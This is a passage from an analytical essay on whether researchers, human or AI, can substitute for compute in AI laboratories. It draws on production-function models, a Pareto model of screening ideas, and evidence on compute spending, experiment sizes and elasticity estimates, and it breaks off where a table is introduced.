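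For the total to be Cobb-Douglas, the laboratory also needs a supply of valuable ideas that it can test with almost no compute. This is the laboratory's version of what Agaltsov and colleagues call a horn of plenty. Candidates include errors that a researcher can find by reading code, and changes to the software around a finished model. If such ideas are few or minor, the laboratory soon runs out of useful things for extra labour to test.

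A technique in Jones's model corresponds to a laboratory's way of doing research. One laboratory might test every change on tiny models and extrapolate to large ones, while another trains full-size models and compares the results. Each laboratory picks the best method it knows for its mix of chips and staff, and uses all its chips and staff on that method. When labour becomes plentiful, the laboratory changes its method, but its list of ideas can stay the same.

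### Reuse and sequence

A laboratory uses up an idea by testing it, whereas a plant can run again next year. Houthakker's function therefore gives the output from the ideas on hand, and the laboratory needs a supply of new ones. If researchers provide them, labour raises output both by finding ideas and by testing them. In the case with an even spread, Y³ = 4.5 ALK, where A is now the density of untested ideas. If a constant share of the staff looks for new ideas and A is proportional to their number, output is proportional to L^(2/3) K^(1/3). With K unchanged, eight times the labour then raises output fourfold, compared with twofold when the list of ideas is fixed.

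Neither model accounts for how findings change the value of later work. The outputs of Houthakker's plants add up, but in a laboratory, two changes that fix the same problem are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. An early experiment may also be worth running mainly because its result helps researchers decide what to try next.

In Jones's model, each technique's efficiency never changes, but an AI laboratory's findings can reduce the compute that all its experiments need. Forethought's research note points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both models leave this out, so they understate what labour can do with fixed chips, unless experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ depends heavily on whether experiments have to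 grow in this way.

Jones's model overstates the returns to scale. In the model, doubling both inputs doubles output, but a research method stays as efficient at a larger scale only if the laboratory has enough new questions to apply it to.

Both models also count only total compute and labour, and ignore the order of the work. Suppose a line of research needs 20 experiments that take three days each, and each depends on the result of the one before. The line then takes at least 60 days. More chips let the laboratory run more lines at once, and better researchers may need fewer steps, but adding chips or people doesn't by itself shorten the line.

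Besides compute and labour, Trammell's model includes the technology for dividing research into parts, coordinating them and combining the results. Effective research effort is the smaller of what the laboratory has and what this technology can absorb. Because the limit applies to compute and labour jointly, a laboratory could have an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between them and still gain little from more of either. Trammell expects AI systems that do research to raise the limit a great deal, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share experiment logs, but not to remove it.

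### Choosing which ideas to run

A third way labour can make up for a lack of compute is that researchers can think of many more ideas than the laboratory can test, and test only the most promising. This works even if every experiment needs exactly the same amount of compute.

Let K be the number of runs the laboratory can afford and L the number of ideas its researchers produce, with L at least as large as K. Suppose the worth of an idea, which we can call its quality, follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent t. Suppose also that researchers can judge quality perfectly before a run. They then run every idea above a cutoff q, chosen so that exactly K ideas pass:

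L q^(−t) = K, so q = (L/K)^(1/t).

The average quality of the ideas above the cutoff is q × t/(t − 1), provided t is above 1 (otherwise the average is infinite). Multiplying by the number of runs gives

Output = t/(t − 1) × L^(1/t) K^(1−1/t).

This is a Cobb-Douglas function. With a t of 2, a laboratory with 100 ideas and 100 runs tests every idea, at an average quality of 2, and has an output of 200. With 10,000 ideas and the same 100 runs, the cutoff is 10, the average quality of a run is 20, and output is about 2,000. A hundredfold increase in labour raises output tenfold, with no change in the size or number of experiments.

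In Jones's model, a heavy tail of overall quality gives a σ of 0 if all techniques need compute and labour in the same ratio. Here it gives a σ of 1, because labour is used to produce ideas and compute to test the selected few. Each run still needs the same amount of compute, but compute per unit of useful output falls as the average quality of runs rises.

The table shows how much a laboratory with a fixed number of runs gains from having more ideas to choose from, compared with having one idea per run. The gain depends on the tail of the distribution of idea quality.

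| Distribution of quality | 10 ideas per run | 100 ideas per run | 10,000 ideas per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, t = 1.5 | 4.6 | 22 | 464 |
| Pareto, t = 2 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| Pareto, t = 3 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 22 |
| Exponential | 3.3 | 5.6 | 10.2 |
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 2.0 |

An exponential distribution is as good as a Pareto with a t of 2 at ten ideas per run, but ten times worse at 10,000. With the exponential, σ is below 1 (0.82 at 100 ideas per run), but output has no ceiling because σ rises towards 1 as ideas become more plentiful. Output has a ceiling if quality has a maximum, as in the last row.

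If ideas either work or fail and all successes are worth the same, there is a simple limit on how much choosing ideas better can increase output. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an AI research system that tested about ten ideas for each published paper it tried to improve on, of which only one worked. Perfect foresight would have saved nine runs out of ten, so it could multiply output by at most 10. The report also cites a project in which about 5,000 ideas led to 21 real innovations. The same calculation gives a limit of about 240 for that project. The report names more efficient ways to discard bad ideas as a goal for future research.

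### What if researchers cannot tell which ideas are good?

If researchers can't judge quality before a run, they might as well pick ideas at random. The average quality of a run is then the average quality of all ideas, which is 2 when t is 2. Once the laboratory has one idea per run, it produces 2K however many more ideas it has, so σ is 0.

The difference is even larger if only the best finding counts. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of ideas for new products, makes this assumption and models ideas as draws from a distribution of quality. If that distribution has a Pareto tail, a laboratory with perfect foresight needs to run only its best idea, whose quality grows in proportion to L^(1/t). Without foresight, the laboratory has to run as many ideas as it can to find the best one, so the best result grows in proportion to K^(1/t) and extra labour adds nothing.

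Real foresight lies somewhere between these extremes. Suppose an idea's quality is the product of two independent Pareto factors, visible promise with a tail exponent of 4 and luck with a tail exponent of 2. Results then have the heavier tail, with an exponent of 2. But researchers can select only on promise, so labour's exponent is 1/4, and a hundredfold increase in labour raises output 3.2-fold instead of the tenfold that perfect foresight would give. A few past experiments with enormous payoffs are therefore weak evidence that more ideas would help, because the payoffs also have to be foreseeable.

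A laboratory may also fail to use the foresight it has. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) models teams that keep the best of a pool of ideas but accept later suggestions from an AI assistant without comparing them. Suppose the laboratory with 10,000 ideas and 100 runs uses half its runs on ideas that nobody has compared. Output falls by only about a quarter, from 2,000 to 1,500, because the 50 best ideas account for most of the original 2,000.

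Additional AI researchers may also duplicate each other's ideas. Models of research often include a parameter λ for this duplication, and Tadepalli's applies it to research effort as a whole. If the number of distinct ideas is proportional to L^λ, labour's exponent in the screening formula falls from 1/t to λ/t. If λ is 0.5 and t is 2, a hundredfold increase in labour again raises output only 3.2-fold. Trammell thinks copies of one model are especially prone to duplication today because they share biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

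AI researchers also need chips to run. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if compute is the bottleneck, a laboratory should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as its best human researcher's, because they would take chips away from experiments. That is right if nobody can rank the ideas, but if someone can, extra ideas of the same average quality help by giving the laboratory more to choose from. When thinking and experiments share the same chips, the screening formula implies that the laboratory should use 1/t of them for thinking, or half if t is 2. Inference Magazine does expect AI researchers to matter more once they can predict better than any human which experiments will work.

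### Davidson's appeal to Jones

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's research note, uses the distinction between the short run and the long run in Jones's 2003 draft to argue that compute may not hold back AI research for long. If millions of AI researchers suddenly joined a laboratory, Davidson expects that progress would speed up only a little at first. He thinks they might take days or weeks to reorganise research to suit abundant labour, after which ρ could be close to 0 and σ close to 1.

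He also says the extra labour could run smaller experiments, design better ones, stop unpromising runs early, think of better algorithms and optimise every part of the software. Running smaller experiments is a change of technique in Jones's sense. Thinking of better algorithms raises output through screening, if researchers can tell which ones are better. Stopping runs early is a partial substitute for foresight, since stopping a failing run a tenth of the way through uses only a tenth of the compute.

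Jones's result supports this argument only if the laboratory can find methods that use very little compute per researcher. For substitution to stay smooth up to 100 units of labour per unit of compute, the threshold N^(1/β) has to reach 100. That takes about 100 methods if β is 1, but about 100,000 if β is 2.5, the value in Jones's simulations. A laboratory that knows too few would have to invent more. Fast thinking would speed up that search, but not the experiments needed to check that a new method gives reliable answers, which may take a lot of compute. For instance, the laboratory would have to train some large models to learn whether results from tiny models carry over to them.

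Jones set out to explain economies in which capital per worker was rising. Davidson's argument requires substitution in the opposite direction, towards less compute per researcher. The model is symmetric, so it allows this, but steady growth in the past is not evidence for substitution towards less compute.

AI's own history has the same limitation. A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's note estimated that over 13 years compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold, while the number of researchers working in parallel had grown only 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The commenter argued that if the two were poor substitutes, one of them should by now be a hard bottleneck. Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to a low σ between labour and compute, but a weaker one if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed far less. By the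 commenter's estimates, compute per researcher rose at least 10,000-fold. This shows that laboratories could use more compute per researcher, but a sudden supply of AI researchers would require them to use less. In Jones's model they could return to their old low-compute methods, because techniques stay in the stock for ever, but those methods may no longer yield anything useful about today's models.

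Davidson mentions an extreme case, credited to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. An unlimited number of AI systems could work through a neural network's arithmetic themselves, and so simulate experiments without any experimental compute. He grants that this is infeasible and uses it only to show that labour can in principle replace compute entirely. But AI systems run on chips, and a model that works through a multiplication in words uses vastly more compute than a chip that performs it directly. With a fixed stock of chips, this substitution would waste compute.

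### Many routes, of which one has to work

Davidson's other argument does not depend on Pareto distributions. A CES function with σ below 1 describes what he calls a weakest-link process, where progress stops if one input stalls. He suggests that AI research may instead follow its strongest link, since there are several routes to better AI and only one has to work. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better experiments, improve scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks), or build a data flywheel, in which models help produce the training data for their successors. Each route has its own ρ, and the laboratory can use whichever makes the most of abundant labour, so a shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked every route.

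Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where progress on one route is not enough. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each of which takes 50 units of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If they make it ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. If they make it a thousand times as efficient, the total is just over 50. Overall efficiency A follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₂ is the efficiency of the process they can improve and A₁ is that of the other. A 1 percent gain in A₂ raises A by 0.5 percent at the start, but by only 0.09 percent after a tenfold improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI also improves the other process.

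To compare this with Davidson's view, suppose two lines of research both start at a level of 1. One is stuck there for lack of compute, while progress on the other is proportional to the square root of labour. The table shows total progress relative to the start.

| Labour | The two lines are alternatives and their gains add up | Both lines are necessary, with 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
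| 100 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 50.5 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 2 |

The flexible line has a σ of 1 in both columns, so we can infer little about research as a whole from a Cobb-Douglas function for one line until we know how the lines combine.

Alternative routes can also run out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the programs that carry out a model's calculations already use 50 percent of a chip's capacity, nobody can make them more than twice as efficient. A laboratory whose flexible routes all have similarly low limits would need a steady supply of new ones. But they note that other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. They also expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, for example in making finished models run faster, and less in the design of model architectures, where checking takes a lot. If so, abundant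 labour would go to the routes that need little compute, as Davidson predicts, while any necessary work on architectures fell behind.

Charles Jones, whose earlier model Davidson cites, now stresses weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), he and Tonetti assume that producing anything, including new ideas, requires a whole range of tasks with a σ below 1 between them, so unlimited output on some tasks still yields limited output overall. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, almost all productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, even though the machines already in use would have kept improving. Because the calculation assumes a σ below 1, it illustrates weak links more than it proves them. They also measured automation by asking ChatGPT, and they call their numbers very preliminary.

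Their model can also accommodate Davidson's argument. Every task is necessary, but each can have many procedures, and a producer uses only the cheapest. For example, a farmer must till the soil but can do it by hand, with an ox or with a tractor. Jones's 2005 model, applied to a laboratory, describes the choice among procedures.

The dispute is then about which of Davidson's routes are alternative procedures for the same task and which are separate tasks. Small and large experiments are alternative procedures if both can show whether a new architecture is better. If small experiments can only suggest candidates and a large run has to confirm each one, they are separate tasks, and the large runs need compute no matter how many researchers there are. Likewise, better scaffolding is an alternative to better architectures only if it can keep raising capabilities without changes to the underlying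 model.

Automation can remove some weak links. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) treats the effect of AI on a research field as depending on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. But growth in their model also funds further research, so the model does not describe a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. Automation also helps only with tasks held up by a shortage of labour. A training run that takes a thousand chips for a week is already automated in the relevant sense, but it remains a bottleneck because chips are scarce.

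Davidson's conclusion requires at least one route that uses little compute, keeps producing gains for a long time and can raise capabilities without equal progress elsewhere. His opponents need at least one task that every route includes and that no procedure can perform without a lot of compute. Screening could weaken that bottleneck, because a laboratory that can predict which candidates will pass a compute-heavy test gets more from each run. To establish a hard limit, his opponents must also assume that laboratories predict this poorly or that the best candidates are not much better than the rest.

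## What is known about the cost and value of AI experiments?

Labour can replace much of a laboratory's compute if experiments differ widely in the compute they need and if those that need little give results that hold for large models. Replacing compute is also easier if a few ideas are far better than the rest and researchers can recognise them in advance. Nobody has collected data to test these conditions directly. But companies' accounts show where compute goes, one open laboratory has published its compute usage by stage, and several groups have retrained old models to find out which discoveries mattered and at what scale.

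### Where the compute goes

Final training runs take up a small part of the compute that AI companies buy for research and development. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The total comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors. Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI spread its research costs over, which affects $2 billion of the $5 billion. It estimated the cost of the final runs from likely cluster sizes, training times and chip prices.

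Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent if one family of video models is excluded.

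We can use these shares to estimate how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford. Suppose it spent all the money left after its final runs on experiments that each cost 1 percent of those runs' combined cost. OpenAI could then have paid for about 940 in a year, Z.ai for 710 and MiniMax for 340. The real numbers must be lower, since the same money also pays for synthetic training data, basic research and many smaller tests. Even so, a leading laboratory can afford more than a handful of near-frontier experiments.

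Chips used for research also sit idle more often than chips in a final run. Denain and Wu mention waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging. More labour could put some of this idle time to use, much as extra hours do in Lagos's model of idle capital. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives an example from Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. During reinforcement learning, some chips generated answers and others used those answers to update the model. The updating chips were idle about 75 percent of the time, waiting for answers. The engineers had already avoided an estimated 54 percent waste among the generating chips by no longer making short answers wait for long ones.

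### Experiments of very different sizes

Building Olmo 3 took 8.3 million chip-hours, not counting synthetic data. Morrison and colleagues found that 82 percent of this went to development, which includes searches for good settings, tests of data mixtures and failed runs. The last column of the table shows each stage's total compute divided by the compute used for its final runs.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours (thousands) | Share used for development | Total relative to final runs |
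|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on raw text | 4,074 | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training on selected data | 2,481 | 97.5% | 40 |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 300 | 92.9% | 14 |
| Training on preferences | 67 | 97.1% | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413 | 91.8% | 12 |
| All stages | 8,335 | 82.2% | 5.6 |

The compute needed for a single complete run differs enormously between stages. Pretraining the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, took 1.05 million chip-hours. Fine-tuning it to follow instructions took 647 chip-hours, and training it on preferences took 661 for one version and 775 for the other. A team can therefore test an idea about fine-tuning or preference training on the full-size model with less than a thousandth of the compute used for pretraining, and doesn't have to wonder whether a result from a small model would carry over. Reinforcement learning for the version that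 reasons at length before answering took much more, about 96,000 chip-hours, or 9 percent of the pretraining run.

Morrison and colleagues do not break development down into single experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) comes closest to listing experiment sizes. It covers 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute of all the experiments reported in the paper behind each one. Nine innovations needed almost no compute. The other 27 ranged from 2 × 10^18 to 4 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, a factor of about 200,000. The eleven that used the most compute account for 98 percent of the total.

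Some of this spread arises because the compute behind a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. But papers from the same year also differ widely. In 2022, the experiments for FlashAttention, a faster way of carrying out a central step in language models, took 6 × 10^20 operations, while a study of how large a model should be for a given amount of data took 170 times as many.

Eight of the nine innovations that needed almost no compute rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so nobody has to train a model to check that the new version works as well. These are good candidates for the nearly compute-free ideas that Houthakker's model requires. But they require many chips for a short time. One used hardware about as fast as 480 Nvidia H100 chips, which would be an obstacle for a small laboratory, though not for a large one.

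Barnett concludes that about half of the 36 innovations could still have been developed if a regulator had capped the compute for each at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He counts every innovation equally, regardless of its value. He also covers only successful innovations, and only the papers that introduced them. Failed attempts and later tests at larger scale may have taken far more compute.

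The evidence supports the assumption that experiments differ widely in their need for compute. It does not show how they differ in their need for labour, because neither Barnett nor Morrison and colleagues report how many weeks of work an experiment took. The elasticity of substitution depends on how much the ratio of compute to labour varies between experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say that how laboratories divide their spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models for research is among the biggest unknowns in the field. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three measures that the company now makes public, which include the allocation of compute but not labour per experiment.

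### Do small experiments predict large results?

In pretraining, only a few ideas can be tested at full size, so researchers try ideas on small models first. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, which is based on an interview, describes how experiments have to pass a test before they reach the people who decide on the big training runs. If small tests are unreliable, researchers discard good ideas and keep bad ones, and the compute floor is higher than the size of the small tests suggests.

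In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined how much the benefits of past discoveries depend on scale. They measured a discovery by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance. Starting from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, they swapped its components for older ones and measured the loss. Most components had a gain below 2, and all of them together had one below 10.

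They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design, at sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that replacing LSTMs with early Transformers improved compute efficiency 352-fold, and that a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data improved it a further 3.7-fold. These two discoveries account for 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms because gains multiply.

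Gundlach and colleagues infer that a shortage of compute would hold back the discovery of new algorithms as well as their use, since a great advance may look modest in a small test or even make a small model worse. Their own experiments are somewhat more encouraging. Training a Transformer to the easy target takes about 10^15 operations, a few seconds on one modern chip, and even there the Transformer was clearly ahead (though part of its lead came from later improvements to the design). A team that tested both designs at several sizes would also have seen the lead grow. Gundlach and colleagues reached their own figure for 2023 this way, extrapolating from tiny models across several orders of magnitude, so anyone who accepts that figure already places considerable trust in small experiments.

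One such extrapolation gave the wrong rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others fitted curves to the results of small training runs and recommended using most additional compute for larger models and comparatively little for more data. Two years later, Hoffmann and others found that model size and data should grow equally. The two rules are similarly efficient at the scale Kaplan's team tested but differ at larger scales, so more tests of the same size would not have exposed the mistake. By Barnett's count, the experiments that corrected it took 10^23 operations.

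This mistake is a less clear case for large experiments than it looks. Later studies traced it to models that were too small, an analysis that left out some of their parameters, and a warm-up phase at the start of training that had the same length whatever the size of the run. More careful work on small models could have fixed the last two problems, so labour might have replaced at least some of the compute.

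Josephson is more pessimistic. His team divided discoveries into those that help at every scale and those that bring little or no benefit until models are large. On a model with 165 million parameters, three of the first kind had a combined gain of about 3.5. The second kind can bring gains of 10 to 50 or more, and he thinks it may account for 99 percent of all progress. For example, researchers tested multi-query attention, which saves memory, in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not scarce. Its value became clear only as models grew.

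The team did not test each discovery at several sizes, and relied partly on which models had adopted it. Its main example of a discovery that needs scale is the Transformer, whose advantage, according to Gundlach and colleagues, grows gradually with compute. A researcher could in principle have calculated how much memory multi-query attention would save in a large model without training one.

DeepSeek-V3 supports Josephson's view better. It performed at least as well as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, though its final run took 2.8 million chip-hours and Meta's took 31 million on more powerful chips. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at scale and took a lot of compute to develop, even though the small final run may seem to show better ideas making up for missing chips. At the chip speeds and rates of use that Denain and Wu assume, the final run took between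 2 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations. By Barnett's count, the experiments for each of DeepSeek's own five innovations took between about 0.1 percent and several percent of that, and four of the five took more than 1 percent.

These totals cover all the runs behind an innovation, so single experiments used less compute. DeepSeek may also have used more than it needed. Still, its chief executive described access to compute as a constraint. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the preprint behind Josephson's essay, he said that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

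The evidence shows that small experiments can reveal something about large models, but that their results need checking. Nobody has measured how small a pretraining experiment can be and still give a useful result, and the minimum size probably differs between kinds of discovery.

### Have near-frontier experiments been necessary?

In Forethought's research note, Davidson uses history to argue that laboratories can do without near-frontier experiments. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it did.

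Barnett's figures fit this argument. The compute behind a published innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.9 to 3.4. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year over a similar period. The experiments therefore shrank by almost 40 percent a year relative to the models they were meant to improve. But Barnett did not count the later, larger tests, which are the ones a sceptic would consider necessary.

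Josephson replies to Davidson that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small next to a frontier training run, but very large by the standards of a few years ago. He suspects that experiments of this size, guided by researchers' taste and by theory, are enough to identify discoveries that work at scale. He therefore concedes that experiments need not be near frontier scale, but his reply also suggests that useful experiments have grown in absolute terms. If that growth continued, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could run fewer of them.

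Gundlach and colleagues' results point to a more serious problem with the claim that progress continued. If the benefit of an old discovery grows with scale, measured efficiency rises whenever training runs grow, even if nobody discovers anything new. In one of their calculations, the measured efficiency of a Transformer with a fixed design rises 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM, only because laboratories train larger and larger versions of it. Relative to an earlier type of Transformer, its efficiency does not improve. A shortage of near-frontier experiments could therefore have held back new discoveries for years without showing up in the usual measures of progress.

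Measuring progress at a fixed level of performance avoids this problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Larger training runs cannot explain this, because the target was fixed. Researchers evidently kept finding improvements, at least for small models. Some of these improvements may have come from large experiments, and some may do little for large models, so the figure supports only part of Davidson's argument.

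Near-frontier experiments may recently have stopped becoming scarcer. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to a projection that Epoch AI cites. Anthropic's training runs are also smaller than many outsiders had assumed. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The largest of these models may still have used more, as a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out.

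At Denain and Wu's prices and rates of use, an experiment of 10^24 operations, one percent of 10^26, costs between $1 million and $6 million. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024 on everything except final runs would have covered at least 800 of them. If the leading laboratories have plenty of near-frontier experiments, their rapid progress in 2025 and 2026 is no evidence that they could manage without such experiments, so the dispute is still open. To settle it, a laboratory would have to restrict some of its teams to small experiments and compare their discoveries with those of unrestricted teams.

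### How unequal are the gains?

The older evidence for heavy tails, which Jones cites, concerns patents and scientists' output. For AI, Josephson quotes an informal description by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei says frontier companies frequently find small improvements with a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and once in a while a very large one of about 10.

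Because gains multiply, a tenfold gain equals about 13 successive 1.2-fold gains. Whether large discoveries matter more than small ones depends on how rare the large ones are. If a laboratory makes 50 small improvements for every tenfold one, the small ones together contribute almost four times as much. Amodei does not say how often each kind occurs, so his description is compatible with a heavy tail but does not establish one.

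Gundlach and colleagues find that gains are distributed very unequally across discoveries. At the scale of 2023, the Transformer alone accounts for 72 percent of the logarithmic gains they reconstruct. Among the changes whose benefit does not depend on scale, a handful have gains near or above 2, while most are below 1.5. But they looked at too few discoveries to distinguish a Pareto distribution from a lognormal, let alone estimate a tail exponent. The inequality also depends on scale, because the Transformer's advantage was much smaller at low compute. Part of the apparent heavy tail developed only after the Transformer was discovered, as laboratories trained larger models.

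The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also test Houthakker's assumption that the outputs of separate plants add up. Multiplying the individual gains from all the changes between the LSTM and the modern Transformer gives a 21.7-fold gain, but combining the changes in one model gave a 7.9-fold gain. In logarithms, the combined gain was about two thirds of the sum of the separate gains. A laboratory that tests many ideas at once should expect its total gain to fall short in a similar way.

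All these figures describe the value of findings, whereas β describes compute efficiency. If the compute each finding required were proportional to its value, the values could be as unequal as incomes while compute efficiency was the same for every finding.

Barnett suggests that future research link the cost of innovations to their gains. We can make a rough attempt for a few innovations by combining his costs with the gains that Gundlach and colleagues report. The table expresses gains as doublings of efficiency, so an eightfold gain counts as three. The gains for the Transformer and the Hoffmann rule are for 2023 scale.

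| Innovation | Operations used in its experiments | Compute-equivalent gain | Doublings per 10^20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 352 | 21 |
| Rotary position embedding (encodes word order) | 1 × 10^20 | below 2 | below 1 |
| RMSNorm (stabilises training) | 1.4 × 10^20 | below 2 | below 0.7 |
| SwiGLU (a component of each layer) | 6 × 10^20 | below 2 | below 0.2 |
| Hoffmann's rule for model size and data | 1 × 10^23 | 3.7 | 0.002 |

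The most compute-efficient of these five discoveries was more than 10,000 times as efficient as the least. The Transformer took the fewest operations and brought by far the largest gain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that value rises in proportion to compute. Its inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips, but the project was not small for its time. If training compute grew 4.1-fold a year until 2023, a typical notable model of 2017 took about 3 × 10^18 operations, less than a tenth of what went into the Transformer paper.

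We can't infer the shape of the tail from five successes. The Transformer is in the table because it turned out to be the most important discovery of its decade, and the compute figures leave out everything that failed. If researchers had tried a thousand other designs before finding it, each using the same amount of compute, the whole search would have yielded 0.02 doublings per 10^20 operations instead of 21. The value of findings is clearly unequal, and compute efficiency probably is too, but the exponent β has not been measured. The labour efficiency of experiments hasn't been measured either, so we don't know whether experiments that save compute tend to need more labour.

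### Can researchers tell in advance?

Screening lets labour replace compute only if researchers can predict which ideas will work. With perfect foresight, the Olmo 3 team would have needed only the final runs, and would have built the same models with 1.5 million chip-hours instead of 8.3 million, a reduction by a factor of 5.6. The table of training stages shows how the possible reduction varies. It is a factor of 3 in pretraining, where the final runs themselves use a lot of compute, but 35 in preference training and 40 in mid-training, where the team compared many data recipes.

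These factors are upper limits on what foresight could save in building this model. They do not show how much foresight the team had, because a team with excellent judgement might spend as much on experiments as one with none, but use them to choose among better ideas. The factors also exclude the benefit of ideas that nobody tested because they looked unpromising.

Researchers' opinions suggest that judgement matters a great deal. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times faster. If the company's compute is the same in both cases, an answer this high is hard to reconcile with a very low elasticity of substitution. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and the best researchers may owe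 their advantage as much to faster coding or better experimental design as to choosing the right ideas.

Researchers have been slow to recognize some large discoveries. They did not at first see the value of multi-query attention, and for two years they followed a mistaken rule for dividing compute, although correcting it was worth a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. In both cases the benefit lay outside the range they had tested, which is where predicting results would save the most compute. They may well predict the outcomes of routine experiments much better.

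A laboratory could measure how well an idea's apparent promise predicts its value at almost no cost. Its researchers or AI models would write down a forecast before each run, and the laboratory would later compare the forecasts with the results. A few thousand comparisons would show how accurate the forecasts are, including for the few ideas that turn out to be worth the most.

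## What do measurements of whole AI laboratories show?

When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory can, for example, run larger experiments, drop methods that take a lot of staff time, test ideas it would otherwise have screened out, or invent methods that suit cheap compute. The records of any single experiment would not show these responses, but the laboratory's total compute and headcount reflect all of them. So the way compute per worker responds to prices measures σ for all of the laboratory's research, even if σ is 0 within every experiment.

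### Compute per worker and relative prices

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of this kind. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, of which DeepMind supplies 11. For each laboratory and year they estimated the headcount L, the average wage w, the rental price r of a unit of compute, and the research compute K. If a laboratory chooses the cheapest combination of inputs and has a CES production function, then

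ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r).

The slope of this line is σ. Each laboratory gets its own constant, so permanent differences between laboratories don't affect the slope.

The estimated slope is 2.58, which means that when relative wages doubled, laboratories used six times as much compute per worker. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Even with the larger standard error, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.3 to 3.9, entirely above 1.

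Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can afford, which is proportional to K/T, where T is the compute it uses for training. The price of one such experiment is proportional to rT, so it rises as training runs grow. The equation becomes

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T.

This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which rises to 0.42 after allowing for data errors. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the Leontief value.

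Both results come from the same history. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and laboratories bought so much more compute per worker that compute's share of their costs rose. If the price of compute is measured by the price of chips, this means compute must be a substitute for researchers. But training runs grew faster than chip prices fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Measured by the price of such an experiment, the same rise in cost share means compute must be a complement to researchers.

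The table shows how the two estimates change with the sample and the method.

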